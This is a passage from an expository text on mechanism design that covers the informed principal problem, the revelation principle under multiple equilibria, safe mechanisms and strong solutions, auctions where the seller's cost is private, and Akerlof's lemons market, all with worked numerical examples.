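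Neither approach contains the other. Myerson's rules permit mechanisms whose equilibrium payoffs are isolated points, and Maskin and Tirole's exclude them. But Maskin and Tirole's approach also applies outside the finite settings that Myerson studied. Mylovanov and Tröger's 2009 paper instead allowed any finite game with several stages. A mechanism played in stages can have fewer reasonable equilibria than the same mechanism played all at once, so a principal may want to use stages to steer the agents.

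Under the first two definitions we can still assume that all types propose the same mechanism. A separate question is whether the principal would lose anything if she could propose only direct mechanisms. Dosis (2016), in *On the Informed Principal Model with Common Values*, examines when that restriction is harmless under common values, and its results differ significantly from those of Maskin and Tirole (1992).

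### More than one equilibrium

So far, each belief came with an equilibrium already chosen. The revelation principle makes the same assumption even when the principal has no private information. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, studies that case and shows how much depends on the assumption. His principal judges a mechanism by the whole set of payoffs that its equilibria could give her. She turns that set into a single number somewhere between the worst payoff and the best, such as the average of the two, and similar sets must get similar numbers.

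Whitmeyer considers a principal who values a mechanism by assigning a number to its set of equilibrium payoffs. He proves that she can restrict herself to truthful direct mechanisms in every environment if and only if that number is always the best payoff in the set, which means she counts on her favourite equilibrium. The "if" half is the classical result, and the "only if" half is new.

His two-agent example shows why. Each agent has type 0 or 1, equally likely and independent. A direct mechanism asks both for their types and makes the pair of reports the outcome. The agents want to do the same thing as each other: each gets 0 if both tell the truth or both lie, and −1 if only one of them lies. The principal gets 3 if both are truthful, 1 if both lie, and 0 if only one lies. (The figures are one instance of Whitmeyer's general formula.)

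There is one equilibrium in which both agents tell the truth and another in which both lie. In every other equilibrium, each agent tells the truth half the time on average, and the principal's expected payoff is 3/4 + 1/4 + 0 = 1. Her possible equilibrium payoffs are therefore 3 and 1.

We now give each agent a third message, C, and add new outcomes that occur when somebody sends it. The table shows what one agent gets, depending on what he and the other agent do.

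| | Other tells the truth | Other lies | Other sends C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Lie | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Send C | −1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |

Sending C beats lying in every column, so nobody lies. Once lying is eliminated, telling the truth beats sending C in both remaining columns. Truth-telling is now the only equilibrium, so nobody sends C and the principal gets 3 for certain.

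No direct mechanism can guarantee the principal 3. To give the principal 3, the outcome has to match the true types for every combination of types, so each agent's two types must send different reports. A direct mechanism allows each agent only two reports, which leaves none for the extra message C. Any direct mechanism that yields 3 is therefore the original one, perhaps with the labels swapped, and it has the same equilibria that yield 1. Whitmeyer also shows that direct mechanisms that nearly reach 3 have other equilibria that yield close to 1. A principal who averages the best and worst cases would value the original direct mechanism at 2 and the mechanism with the extra message at 3.

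He extends the example to any finite set of payoffs by arranging more types in a circle and letting the agents coordinate on how far round the circle to shift their reports. The agents' payoffs in the example depend on each other's types, but the theorem also holds with private values and independent types.

Economists already knew a weaker result, that an indirect mechanism can sometimes rule out bad outcomes when its direct counterpart can't. Dasgupta and colleagues warned of this in 1979. Whitmeyer cites a 1989 example by Thomas Palfrey and Sanjay Srivastava, in which an indirect mechanism fully implements a goal but every equivalent direct mechanism has additional equilibrium outcomes. He also lists Rafael Repullo's 1985 work on the subject. Those results apply to a designer who requires every equilibrium to be good, whereas Whitmeyer's theorem also covers one who only gives the bad equilibria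 some weight.

The problem is worse for an informed principal because her types can prefer different equilibria. A proposal may also attract a type under one equilibrium but not under another, as when the players respond to an unexpected double auction by never trading.

Dominant strategies only partly help here. If truth-telling is strictly better than every other report whatever the others do, no other equilibrium can exist. But the truthful bid in a second-price auction is only weakly dominant, meaning that it is never worse than another bid but is sometimes no better. The auction therefore has another equilibrium, in which one bidder always bids the maximum and the other always bids zero. An informed seller who proposed such an auction would not have to worry about what the bidders inferred about her cost, but she would still rely on them not to play that equilibrium. A seller who posts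 a price to a single buyer has less to worry about, because the buyer's decision doesn't depend on anyone else's and he is indifferent only if his value exactly equals the price.

### Paying to remove the other equilibria

Whitmeyer finds that when the principal can use money, she has almost no need for optimism about which equilibrium is played. Suppose that values are private, types are independent, payoffs are linear in money, the principal can set payments of any size, and any two types of an agent compare the outcomes differently. Then, for any mechanism and any equilibrium of it that satisfies interim participation, there is a direct mechanism whose only equilibrium is truthful, satisfies interim participation, and pays the principal as close to the original amount as she likes.

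The method starts from a direct mechanism in which honesty is strictly best on average, and adds side payments that average to zero when the others are honest. With two agents, each equally likely to be high or low, the side payments are a game of matching pennies. Agent 1 receives a bonus if the two reports match and pays the same amount if they differ, and agent 2 faces the reverse. If agent 2 is honest, his report is high half the time, so agent 1's expected side payment is zero whatever she reports, and honesty remains strictly best for her on average.

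Suppose instead that agent 2 reports "high" too often. Agent 1 then wants to report "high" too, which makes agent 2 want to report "low". On its own, this game has only one equilibrium, in which both report "high" half the time, as honest agents would. When the stakes are large enough, any equilibrium of the whole mechanism must be close to those frequencies. Each agent then faces roughly the reports that honest agents would make, so honesty is strictly best for her and the dishonest equilibria disappear. For technical reasons, one agent's stakes have to grow much more slowly than the others'.

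The result is strong for Bayesian mechanisms, but the side payment makes them more dependent on beliefs. If the stake is 100 and agent 1 thinks that agent 2 is high with probability 0.51 rather than 0.5, a low type gains 4 from the side payment by reporting "high". An honest agent can also lose 100 by bad luck, so the mechanism violates ex post participation. A principal who chose dominant strategies to avoid relying on beliefs would give up both that robustness and ex post participation by switching to this mechanism.

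### A prior the principal does not know

Whitmeyer next supposes that the agents know the prior over their types, while the principal knows only a set of priors that contains it. A direct mechanism built from an equilibrium under one prior may not be truthful under another. Under the mediator's plan for a buyer and a seller, for example, a small change in the odds made the seller lie.

The condition that avoids this failure is *common interim beliefs*, which requires that once an agent with at least two types knows her own type, every prior in the set gives her the same beliefs about the others. If the condition does not hold, Whitmeyer can construct an environment, even one with private values, in which some indirect mechanism beats every direct mechanism that is truthful under all the priors. This is true for any attitude to uncertainty.

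When two or more agents have private information, the condition holds only if the principal knows the prior exactly. Suppose two priors p and q satisfy it, and there are two agents with at least two types each. Because agent 1's beliefs about agent 2 are the same under both priors, the ratio p/q can depend only on agent 1's type. By the same argument, it can depend only on agent 2's type. The ratio must therefore be constant, and since each prior's probabilities add up to one, the constant is one and the priors are identical.

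Common interim beliefs can hold for a set of several priors if only one agent has private information, but even then there is a gap. Suppose agent 2 has type 0 or 1, and agent 1's only private information is whether type 0 has probability 3/4 or 1/4. The outcome is also 0 or 1. The principal and agent 1 both get 1 if the outcome matches agent 2's type and nothing otherwise. Agent 2 prefers outcome 0 whatever his type.

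An indirect mechanism can let agent 1 choose the outcome. He picks the one that matches agent 2's likelier type, so the principal's expected payoff is 3/4 under either prior. In a direct mechanism, agent 1 has no type to report, and agent 2's report is useless because both of his types want outcome 0. The principal can only fix the probability of each outcome in advance. If she always chooses 0, her expected payoff is 3/4 under one prior and 1/4 under the other. If she tosses a coin, it is 1/2 under both. Direct mechanisms are good enough only if the principal evaluates them at the most favourable prior, which adds to the optimism already assumed.

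The direct mechanism fails here because agents report only their own types. If they also report the prior, the second layer of optimism becomes unnecessary, and only the assumption about the favourite equilibrium remains. Attar, Campioni and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping the Agents in the Dark*, propose a similar remedy for settings with several competing principals. The classical principle assumes a single uninformed principal, and they restore a version of it by having agents report both their types and the private signals they received from the other principals.

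An informed principal knows more than the agents, but she faces a related obstacle. The agents could form many different beliefs about her from her proposal, and a direct mechanism that is truthful at one belief may not be truthful at another. Under private values, dominant strategies remove this obstacle in both settings, because the conditions for truth-telling don't depend on beliefs. But they don't help a principal who doesn't know the prior identify which dominant-strategy mechanism gives her the highest expected payoff. They also don't help in the two-outcome example, where agent 1 has no dominant strategy when he is allowed to choose, because his best choice depends on agent 2's type.

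### When refusing depends on beliefs

The argument so far assumes that an agent who refuses gets a fixed amount. In the disputes that Balzer and Schneider study, that amount depends on what the parties have inferred about one another, and even inscrutability can fail.

In an invented example, the principal in a lawsuit is equally likely to have a strong case or a weak one. If the agent refuses to settle and believes that her case is strong with probability b, the trial is worth 10 − 8b² to him. He expects 10 if he is sure that her case is weak, 2 if he is sure that it is strong, and 8 if he thinks the odds are even. He therefore expects 8 if he stays uninformed, but only 6, the average of 10 and 2, if he is going to learn how strong her case is. Learning more can hurt him because the other side adjusts its conduct at trial to what he is known to know, which could not happen to someone deciding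 alone.

Suppose the two types of principal propose different settlements, and neither wants to imitate the other. The agent learns her type from the proposal and accepts 2 from a strong principal and 10 from a weak one, or 6 on average. If both types instead proposed a single mechanism that gave the same payments, the agent would still think the two types equally likely. He would expect 6 from accepting and 8 from refusing, so he would refuse. The grand mechanism from the inscrutability proof therefore fails.

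The same difficulty affects the agents' decisions to participate. In an ordinary sale, we can replace a mechanism that some types refuse with one that everyone accepts and that gives those types no trade and no payment. But when refusals are public, the other players learn something about an agent who refuses. Balzer and Schneider explain that a designer can gain from having some types of one agent refuse, since what the others learn may make refusing less attractive to another agent. A search limited to mechanisms that everyone accepts would miss this gain.

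The proposed remedy is *informational punishment*, in which players give information in advance to a device that publishes a garbled version only after a refusal. To restore inscrutability, the device records the mechanism that each type of principal would have proposed. In the lawsuit, it would reveal after a refusal whether the principal's case was strong or weak. An agent considering refusal then expects the average of 10 and 2, which is 6, so the single mechanism is acceptable again. Nobody refuses in equilibrium, so the device never publishes anything, and no player gains by giving it false information.

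This works only if the available mechanisms can reproduce what happens after a refusal and apply different rules to different reported types, and if the players cannot commit to ignoring what the device publishes. Most importantly, the device must follow a rule fixed in advance. If the journalist or lawyer holding the information could decide what to say after hearing it, the announcement would be cheap talk, and the results would not carry over.

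Dominant strategies don't remove this failure. Truth-telling is still best inside the mechanism, but ex post participation no longer ensures that the agent accepts. A settlement that gives him 10 against a weak principal and 2 against a strong one satisfies him in each case once he knows her type, but he refuses it when he thinks the two types are equally likely. If his outside option were fixed, participation that held for every combination of types would also hold on average. Here the outside option is worth 10 − 8b² when he believes the principal is strong with probability b, so at even odds it is worth 8 and the settlement only 6. The agent would accept a settlement of 12 against a weak principal and 4 against a strong one at every belief, because 12 − 8b is never less than 10 − 8b². At even odds that costs the principal 8 on average, as much as she would pay to satisfy his prior belief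 alone and 2 more than the separate proposals cost her.

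## How does dominant-strategy implementation avoid the problem?

In an ordinary sale, a bidder who refuses to take part gets zero whatever anyone believes about the seller. Suppose a seller with cost c faces two bidders whose values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and proposes a second-price auction with a reserve price r. The higher bidder wins if her bid is at least r, and she pays the larger of r and the other bid.

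The seller makes a sale unless both values are below r, so the probability of a sale is 1 − r². She receives at least r. With probability (1 − r)² both values exceed r, and the price is then the lower value, which on average is (1 − r)/3 above r. Her expected profit is therefore

(r − c)(1 − r²) + (1 − r)³/3.

The derivative is 2r(1 + c − 2r), so the seller's best reserve is r = (1 + c)/2. A bidder who sees a reserve of 0.6 can work out that the cost is 0.2, but she has no use for the information. If her value is 0.8, she should bid 0.8 whatever the cost, because her bid determines only whether she wins, not the price she pays.

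### Why the agents' inferences stop mattering

The same holds for any dominant-strategy mechanism, as long as values are private and an agent who refuses to participate gets a fixed payoff. The argument has four steps.

1. Take any belief that the agents might form about the principal's type when they see her proposal. With private values, this belief doesn't change what any outcome is worth to them. An agent who accepts and reports truthfully gets at least zero, and at least as much as she would get by lying, whatever the other agents and the principal report. So she accepts and reports truthfully at this belief.
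2. The belief in step 1 was arbitrary, so the agents accept and report truthfully at every belief. If the principal also reports truthfully, the mechanism is feasible at all of them. With a posted price or an announced reserve, she has nothing to report.
3. Each type of principal can therefore work out what a proposal will earn her from the distribution of the agents' types alone. To find her best dominant-strategy mechanism, she solves an ordinary optimisation problem, as a designer without private information would.
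4. All types choose from the same list of mechanisms, and what a mechanism earns for one type doesn't depend on which other types propose it. No type can gain by imitating another, because she could have chosen the other's mechanism in the first place. The types can therefore propose different mechanisms openly, and revealing themselves costs them nothing.

In the auction, a seller with cost 0 sets a reserve of 0.5 and expects to earn 5/12, or about 0.417. A seller with cost 0.5 sets a reserve of 0.75. If the seller with cost 0 also set a reserve of 0.75, the bidders might think her cost was 0.5, but they would bid as before and she would expect to earn only 0.333.

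These steps show that a dominant-strategy mechanism works whatever the agents infer, but they leave open whether the principal could do better with another kind of mechanism. The double auction seemed to pay low-cost sellers more than any posted price could.

### Safe mechanisms

When types are independent, agents learn nothing about each other from the principal's proposal, so she has to worry only about what they infer about her. Dominant strategies protect her against those inferences and also make each agent's choice independent of the agent's own beliefs about the other agents.

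Myerson used a weaker requirement. A direct mechanism is *safe* if it would stay truthful and acceptable if the agents learned the principal's type. Mylovanov and Tröger (2008), in *Optimal Auction Design and Irrelevance of Privacy of Information*, extended the definition to continuous types. For a seller and two bidders, let U₁(r₁ | t₁, c) be bidder 1's expected payoff when her value is t₁, she reports r₁, the seller's cost is c, and the seller and bidder 2 are honest. The average runs over bidder 2's values but not over the seller's costs. The mechanism is safe if

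- U₁(t₁ | t₁, c) ≥ U₁(r₁ | t₁, c) for every t₁, r₁ and c, and likewise for bidder 2;
- U₁(t₁ | t₁, c) ≥ 0 for every t₁ and c, and likewise for bidder 2;
- a seller with cost c expects at least as much from reporting c as from reporting any other cost.

A safe mechanism is feasible at every belief about the seller. If bidder 1 thinks that the cost is c with probability b(c), she compares

Σ b(c) U₁(t₁ | t₁, c) with Σ b(c) U₁(r₁ | t₁, c).

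Each term on the left is at least as large as the matching term on the right, so the left-hand sum is at least as large as the right-hand sum for any weights b(c). The same reasoning applies to participation.

A dominant-strategy mechanism is safe whenever the seller reports honestly, because if bidder 1's inequalities hold for every value that bidder 2 could have, they also hold on average. With a single buyer, there is no other agent to average over, so the buyer's conditions for safety are the same as those for a dominant-strategy mechanism. In his model of one seller and one buyer, Nishimura calls a safe allocation "belief-free" for the buyer.

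Dominance isn't necessary when there are several agents. Consider a first-price auction with an announced reserve r and two bidders with uniform values. In equilibrium, a bidder with value t of at least r bids

(t² + r²)/(2t).

To check this, suppose bidder 1 bids as if her value were s. She wins with probability s, so her expected payoff is t₁s − (s² + r²)/2, which is largest at s = t₁. With a value of 0.8 and a reserve of 0.5, she bids 0.556.

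The seller's cost doesn't appear in this calculation. Once bidder 1 knows the reserve, she would learn nothing more about her chance of winning or the price from the cost, so the auction is safe. But it isn't dominant-strategy incentive compatible. If bidder 1 found out that bidder 2's value was 0.55, she would bid as if her own value were 0.56 and pay about 0.50. The argument depends on independent types. If a low cost made it more likely that the other bidder had a low value, a bidder who learned the cost would want to change her bid.

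### A secret reserve

Suppose instead that the seller seals her reserve in an envelope and opens it after the bids arrive. In a first-price auction, the winner's bid sets the price and the reserve determines only whether there is a sale, so the seller's best reserve is her cost.

Let the cost also be uniform between 0 and 1. If bidder 2 bids two-thirds of his value, a bid of b (up to 2/3) beats his bid with probability 3b/2 and meets the reserve with probability b. Bidder 1 therefore expects

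(t₁ − b) · 3b²/2,

which is largest at b = 2t₁/3. It is thus an equilibrium for both to bid two-thirds of their values, and the auction is feasible at the prior belief.

A bidder with value 0.9 bids 0.6. If she learned that the cost was 0, she would know that any bid meets the reserve. Her expected payoff from bidding b would then be (0.9 − b) · 3b/2, so she would lower her bid to 0.45, which maximizes it. An auction with a secret reserve is therefore not safe.

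The next table compares the seller's expected profits. The figures for the announced reserve apply to both auction formats, since in both the same bidder wins and a bidder with value t pays (t² + r²)/2 on average. The figures for the secret reserve hold if the bidders keep their prior belief about the cost.

| Seller's cost | Best announced reserve | Profit with announced reserve | Profit with secret reserve |
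|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.444 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.246 | 0.206 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.115 | 0.038 |
| 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.030 | 0 |
| Average over all costs | | 0.146 | 0.111 |

Sellers with costs below about 0.10 earn more with a secret reserve, and the others earn less. The pattern was the same in the double auction, where sellers with costs below 0.146 did better than with a posted price. In both cases, the gain depends on buyers not knowing that the seller's cost is low.

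### Strong solutions

A safe mechanism can still be a poor one. Never selling the object, for example, is safe because nobody can gain by lying and nobody loses by taking part. To rule out such cases, Myerson also required that the mechanism be undominated. One feasible mechanism *dominates* another if every type of the principal earns at least as much from it and some types earn more. A *strong solution* is a safe mechanism that no feasible mechanism dominates. The rival mechanisms need to be feasible only at the prior belief, so they include mechanisms that hide the principal's type.

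Not every problem has a strong solution, but when a problem has more than one, they all give each type of the principal the same payoff. If two strong solutions gave some type different payoffs, we could combine them by assigning each type the mechanism that gives it the higher payoff. The combined mechanism would be safe because both original mechanisms are safe, and it would dominate at least one of them, which contradicts the definition of a strong solution as undominated.

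Myerson proved that, when there are finitely many types and outcomes, a strong solution is always an equilibrium of the mechanism-selection game. Mylovanov and Tröger sketch a proof that also covers continuous types. Suppose every type of the principal is expected to propose a strong solution M, and consider a rival mechanism G.

- Take the auxiliary game described earlier, in which each type either takes her payoff from M or proposes G. Let the agents respond to G in the full game as they do in an equilibrium of the auxiliary game.
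- If some types earned more from G than from M, consider the outcome in which the types that choose G play it and the rest play M.
- The agents would go along with this. In G they act on a correct belief about who proposes it. M is safe, so they accept it and tell the truth even though they know that some types have left.
- The whole arrangement is therefore feasible at the prior belief. It pays no type less than M does, and it pays some types more, so it dominates M. That contradicts the assumption that M is a strong solution, so no type gains from G.

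The third step requires M to be safe. If M were truthful only on average over all the principal's types, it might no longer be truthful once some types proposed G.

Myerson also showed that every strong solution is a neutral optimum, the concept he proposed for choosing among equilibria in general.

### When the principal's privacy is irrelevant

It would be hard to check directly that a mechanism is undominated, because there are so many feasible mechanisms to compare it with. Mylovanov and Tröger's 2008 paper gives a simple sufficient condition, which is that values are private and some full-information optimum is also an ex-ante optimum. A *full-information optimum* gives each type of the principal the mechanism she would choose if her type were publicly known. An *ex-ante optimum* is the feasible mechanism with the highest expected payoff to the principal before she learns her type.

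Under this condition, that full-information optimum is a strong solution. We need to check that it is safe and that nothing dominates it.

The mechanism for each type of principal has to be truthful and acceptable when the agents know that type. Safety requires exactly this of the agents, so their conditions hold by construction.

The seller, who is the principal, has no reason to misreport her cost. If her cost is 0, she could report 0.5 and get the mechanism meant for that cost. Under private values, the bidders' payoffs don't depend on her cost, so they would still accept that mechanism and report truthfully if they knew that her cost was 0. She could therefore have chosen it under full information, and the mechanism she did choose is at least as good for her. This argument depends on private values. When a car's quality affects buyers' payoffs, the owner of a bad car would gladly take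 the terms that buyers offer to the known owner of a good one.

Finally, the full-information optimum is also an ex-ante optimum, so no feasible mechanism gives the principal a higher average payoff over her types. A mechanism that dominated it would give her a higher average payoff, so the full-information optimum is undominated and therefore a strong solution.

When the condition holds, the principal would choose the same mechanism before she learns her type, after she learns it privately, or after everyone learns it. The time inconsistency and the leak of information disappear. In an earlier version of their 2013 paper, Mylovanov and Tröger add that such a principal is indifferent between signing a long-term contract early and offering a short-term one later. They suggest that this may help explain why complete long-term contracts are sometimes missing in practice.

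### What happens to the double auction

In the sale to a single buyer, with cost and value both uniform between 0 and 1, posted prices are the full-information optimum. To apply the condition, we have to show that no other mechanism, including those that hide the cost, gives a higher average profit. It is useful to prove this for every belief about the cost, not just the prior.

For any belief q about the cost and any mechanism feasible at q, let p(c, v) be the probability of trade when the cost is c and the buyer's value is v, and let P(v) be its average over costs, weighted by q. With private values, the buyer cares only about this average and his average payment. *Neutral Optimum in Private-Values Settings* (Mylovanov and Tröger, 2026) treats this property as the crucial implication of private values.

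Consider two buyers whose values are v and slightly more than v. The second could report v and get what the first gets, plus the difference in their values times P(v). Truthful reporting therefore requires the buyer's expected payoff U(v) to rise at the rate P(v):

U(v) = U(0) + ∫₀ᵛ P(s) ds.

When we average this over buyers, P(s) counts once for every buyer with a value above s, and the share of such buyers is 1 − s. The buyer's average payoff is therefore U(0) plus the average of (1 − v)P(v).

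The seller gets the gains from trade, which average (v − c)p(c, v), minus what the buyer gets. Her average profit is the average of

(v − c)p(c, v) − (1 − v)p(c, v) = (2v − 1 − c)p(c, v),

minus U(0). Since the buyer can refuse, U(0) is at least zero. The most she can hope for is to trade whenever 2v − 1 is at least c, never trade otherwise, and leave a buyer with value 0 with nothing. A seller who posts the price (1 + c)/2 does exactly this. The belief q played no part in finding the best rule, so posted prices give the highest average profit at every belief. That profit is the average of (1 − c)²/4, weighted by q.

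Suppose a group of sellers all gained by proposing a different mechanism, and the buyer, on seeing it, believed that the seller belonged to this group. Each of them would earn more than (1 − c)²/4, so their average profit under that belief would exceed the average of (1 − c)²/4. No mechanism can give a higher average, so no such group exists. The argument still holds if some sellers in the group earn the same after switching, as long as others gain.

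For the double auction, the group consists of sellers with costs between 0 and 0.146. If the buyer kept his prior belief, these sellers would earn 0.230 on average, compared with 0.215 from posting prices. But once the buyer knows that the cost lies in this range, no mechanism can give them more than 0.215 on average, so they can't all receive the payoffs that made the auction attractive.

If the auction is proposed and the buyer keeps his prior belief, he will prepare for asks from sellers with costs of 0.3 or 0.6, even though those sellers lose by proposing it. But he can revise that belief, and by the argument for strong solutions, at least one response to the auction leaves every seller content to post a price. Yilankaya also concluded that a take-it-or-leave-it offer is optimal again once we model the seller's choice of mechanism. The same reasoning applies to the secret reserve, as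 the profit formula for several bidders shows.

### Why hiding the cost doesn't help

When a principal hides her type, generous terms from one type can make up for harsh terms from another. Maskin and Tirole described this as an exchange of slack between the principal's types.

Mylovanov and Tröger (2013) explain why sellers with different costs have nothing to exchange in the sale. Whatever the seller's cost, the buyer's payoff rises with his value, so the buyer with the lowest value is always the hardest to attract. Posted prices leave him with a payoff of exactly zero at every cost, so no seller gives him anything extra that another seller could take back.

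They turn this observation into a general condition for environments in which payoffs are linear in types. If each player's payoff from every outcome, measured relative to the disagreement outcome, rises with her type, then the full-information optimum is ex-ante optimal at every belief, so it does not matter that the principal's type is private. The condition also holds if a player's payoff falls with her type for every outcome, since we can relabel the types. It fails if an agent's payoff rises with his type for some outcomes and falls for others, for example when each trader already owns part of the good.

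### Myerson's auction with a private cost

Myerson's 1981 paper assumed that everyone knew the seller's value for the object. The calculation for one buyer extends to his model with any number of bidders. For a bidder whose value is at most t with probability Fᵢ(t), with density fᵢ(t), define the *virtual value*

wᵢ(t) = t − (1 − Fᵢ(t))/fᵢ(t).

The seller's average profit is then the sum over bidders of the average of (wᵢ(tᵢ) − c) times the probability that bidder i gets the object, minus the total payoffs bidders would get at their lowest possible values. If virtual values rise with values, the seller's best rule is to give the object to the bidder with the highest virtual value, as long as that virtual value is at least c. The winner pays the lowest value she could have reported and still won. This rule is a dominant-strategy mechanism when each bidder knows her own value.

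For values uniform between 0 and 1, the virtual value is 2t − 1. It is at least the seller's cost c when t is at least (1 + c)/2, which gives the reserve price found above. The reserve doesn't depend on the number of bidders, so a seller with cost 0 should set it at 0.5 whether there is one bidder or twenty.

When the bidders differ, the rule is no longer an ordinary second-price auction. Suppose bidder 1's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and bidder 2's is uniform between 0 and 2. Their virtual values are 2t₁ − 1 and 2t₂ − 2, so bidder 2 wins only if his value exceeds hers by more than 0.5. With a cost of c, their reserve prices are (1 + c)/2 and 1 + c/2. If c = 0, t₁ = 0.8 and t₂ = 1.2, bidder 1 wins although bidder 2 values the object more. She pays 0.7, the lowest value at which she would still have won. Changing the cost would change the reserve prices but not the 0.5 margin.

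The seller's best rule for each cost and combination of values depends only on that cost and those values, so the same rule is best under any distribution of costs, including one that puts all its weight on a single cost. The full-information optimum is therefore also ex-ante optimal, and Mylovanov and Tröger (2008) conclude that it is a strong solution. A seller with a privately known cost can run the auction that Myerson recommended for a seller whose cost everyone knows.

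The result still holds when virtual values don't always rise with values. Myerson's rule then uses averages of the virtual value over some ranges, and these averages don't depend on the cost either. The result also allows the bidders' valuations to depend on each other's information, as when one bidder knows something about a painting that would affect what the others would pay. It requires only that the bidders' payoffs not depend on the seller's private information. When valuations are interdependent, the mechanism is still safe, but honesty is no longer a dominant strategy, because a false report by one bidder changes how much another should want the object.

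The auction result also supports some models of resale that assume new bidders know the winner's value for the object when she resells it.

### Quantities, procurement and earlier results

The 2008 paper also applies the condition to divisible goods, where the principal chooses quantities. An example is a monopolist who knows her production cost and sells to consumers with privately known tastes. The extension requires some regularity assumptions about the distribution of the consumers' types and the shape of their payoffs.

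As an illustration, suppose that a consumer of type t, uniform between 0 and 1, gets tq − q²/2 from a quantity q, and that each unit costs the seller c. The virtual surplus is (2t − 1 − c)q − q²/2, so the best quantity for the seller to supply is 2t − 1 − c, or nothing if this is negative. She can bring this about by charging

(1 + c)q/2 − q²/4

for a quantity q and letting the consumer choose. The price list reveals her cost, since the price per unit of a very small quantity is close to (1 + c)/2. But the consumer needs only the price list to make his choice, so the seller loses nothing by revealing it.

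Several economists had found cases of irrelevance one at a time. Maskin and Tirole (1990) found the first, for one agent with two possible types and payoffs linear in money. Tan (1996), in *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms for an Informed Buyer*, studied a buyer, such as a government agency, who wants to award a contract to one of several suppliers. The suppliers have private information, and so does the buyer, about her demand. Tan found that the buyer should reveal her demand in the contract offer, announce a reserve price in advance and hold a first-price sealed-bid auction. He also identified circumstances in which any second-price auction would give the buyer less than the best first-price auction. A buyer who then chose the second-price format for its dominant strategies would accept a lower payoff for protection she didn't need, since the first-price auction with an announced reserve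 already works when the suppliers know her demand.

Yilankaya's result for bilateral trade came three years later. According to the 2008 paper, he and Tan both explicitly relied on a version of the condition that the full-information optimum is also ex-ante optimal. The paper lists two further cases from 2008. Vasiliki Skreta studied an auctioneer with private information about the bidders' valuations, and Filippo Balestrieri studied a buyer who privately knows how well each supplier's input suits her.

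### A floor under the seller's profit

A strong solution is one equilibrium outcome, but there might be others. With one buyer, we can rule them out if the seller may propose any fixed price.

A seller with cost c can always propose the price (1 + c)/2. The buyer accepts if his value is higher and refuses if it is lower, whatever he believes about her cost, so the seller's expected payoff is at least (1 − c)²/4 in every equilibrium. Mylovanov and Tröger proved a general version of this lower bound in 2025 for payoffs that are feasible at every belief.

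No equilibrium can give any type of seller a higher payoff than posted prices do. If one did, every other type would still get at least its posted-price payoff because of the floor, so the equilibrium outcome would dominate posted prices. That is impossible because posted prices are a strong solution, so nothing dominates them. Every equilibrium therefore gives a seller with cost c a payoff of exactly (1 − c)²/4.

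This rules out the equilibrium in which all sellers propose the double auction. A seller with cost 0.5 would earn 0.031 in the auction but 0.063 by posting a price of 0.75. The other sellers with costs above 0.146 would leave the auction for the same reason.

With several bidders, the seller's guaranteed profit is lower. The natural equivalent of a posted price is a second-price auction with a reserve, but if one bidder bids the maximum and the others don't compete, the seller receives no more than the reserve price. Proposing the best auction therefore doesn't guarantee the seller its usual profit, and Mylovanov and Tröger were unable to prove that the seller earns the same profit in every equilibrium when there are several bidders.

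The seller can still guarantee herself an expected profit by approaching the bidders in turn. If her cost is 0, she could offer the object to bidder 1 at 0.625 and, if bidder 1 declines, to bidder 2 at 0.5. Each bidder answers at most once, and the best answer depends only on that bidder's own value. The seller expects to earn 0.391, which is 94% of the 0.417 she would earn from the auction if both bidders were truthful. This guarantee assumes that neither bidder blocks the whole procedure because he or she expects the other to do so.

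## What if the principal's information matters to the agents themselves?

A seller's cost doesn't change what an object is worth to a bidder, but her other information may. Suppose only the seller knows whether a painting is an old master, worth 100 to a bidder, or a copy, worth 20. In a second-price auction, a bidder's dominant strategy is to bid his estimate of the painting's worth, whatever the others bid. That estimate depends on his beliefs about what the seller knows. It is 60 if he thinks the two cases equally likely and 84 if he puts the chance of an old master at 80%. If a high reserve price persuades him that the painting is genuine, he bids more.

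The argument that inferences about the principal don't affect dominant strategies assumes private values, so an agent's value for each outcome doesn't depend on what the agent believes about the principal. Under common values it does, and the argument no longer holds.

### The market for lemons

The standard example is the used-car market in George Akerlof's 1970 article on "lemons", or bad cars. Suppose a bad car is worth $2,000 to its owner and $3,000 to a buyer, and a good car is worth $5,000 to its owner and $6,000 to a buyer. The owner proposes the terms of sale, and only she knows the car's quality.

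If the buyer also knew the quality, the owner would charge 3 for a bad car and 6 for a good one, and would gain 1 either way. In the corresponding direct mechanism, the owner reports the quality and the buyer pays the matching price. The buyer has nothing to report, so he can't gain by lying, and he breaks even on either car if the owner is honest. These terms therefore meet the definition of a dominant-strategy mechanism, but they fail because the owner of a bad car gains 4 by calling it good and only 1 by telling the truth.

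With private values, a seller isn't tempted to pose as another type, because she could get that type's terms even under full information. But a buyer who knows a car is bad won't pay 6 for it, so its owner can get that price only by deceiving the buyer. Balkenborg and Makris (2015), in *An Undominated Mechanism for a Class of Informed Principal Problems with Common Values*, note that the full-information optimum is typically not incentive compatible with common values.

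With a single posted price, the owner no longer has to report anything, but the problem remains. A buyer who thinks the car is good with probability b will pay up to 3 + 3b. He will accept a price whatever his belief only if it is at most 3, and the owner of a good car would rather keep it than sell at 3. At even odds the buyer will pay up to 4.5, which is less than the 5 that the owner of a good car requires. Owners of good cars therefore don't sell, the buyer realises that the cars on offer are bad, and the price falls to 3. Good cars go unsold although buyers value them more than their owners do.

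### The best safe mechanism

A safe mechanism, which stays truthful and acceptable even if the agents learn the principal's type, still works under common values. However, getting the principal to report her type honestly now requires giving up some payoff, which it did not under private values.

Maskin and Tirole (1992) centred their analysis on the best safe mechanism, which they called the *Rothschild–Stiglitz–Wilson (RSW) allocation*. The name comes from 1970s work on insurance markets by Michael Rothschild, Joseph Stiglitz and Charles Wilson.

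A single safe mechanism can be best for every type of the principal at once. It gives each type the terms meant for her in the safe mechanism where her payoff is highest. The agents' conditions still hold because they apply to each type separately. If type s imitates type t, she gets what she would have got by imitating t in t's best safe mechanism. Because that mechanism is safe, she would have done at least as well there by being honest, and she does at least as well as that in her own best safe mechanism. She therefore has no reason to imitate another type.

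When higher types have more valuable goods, one computes the RSW allocation from the lowest type up. The lowest type gets her full-information terms, since no other type wants to imitate her. Each higher type then gets the best terms that the agent would accept knowing her type and that would not tempt the type just below to imitate her.

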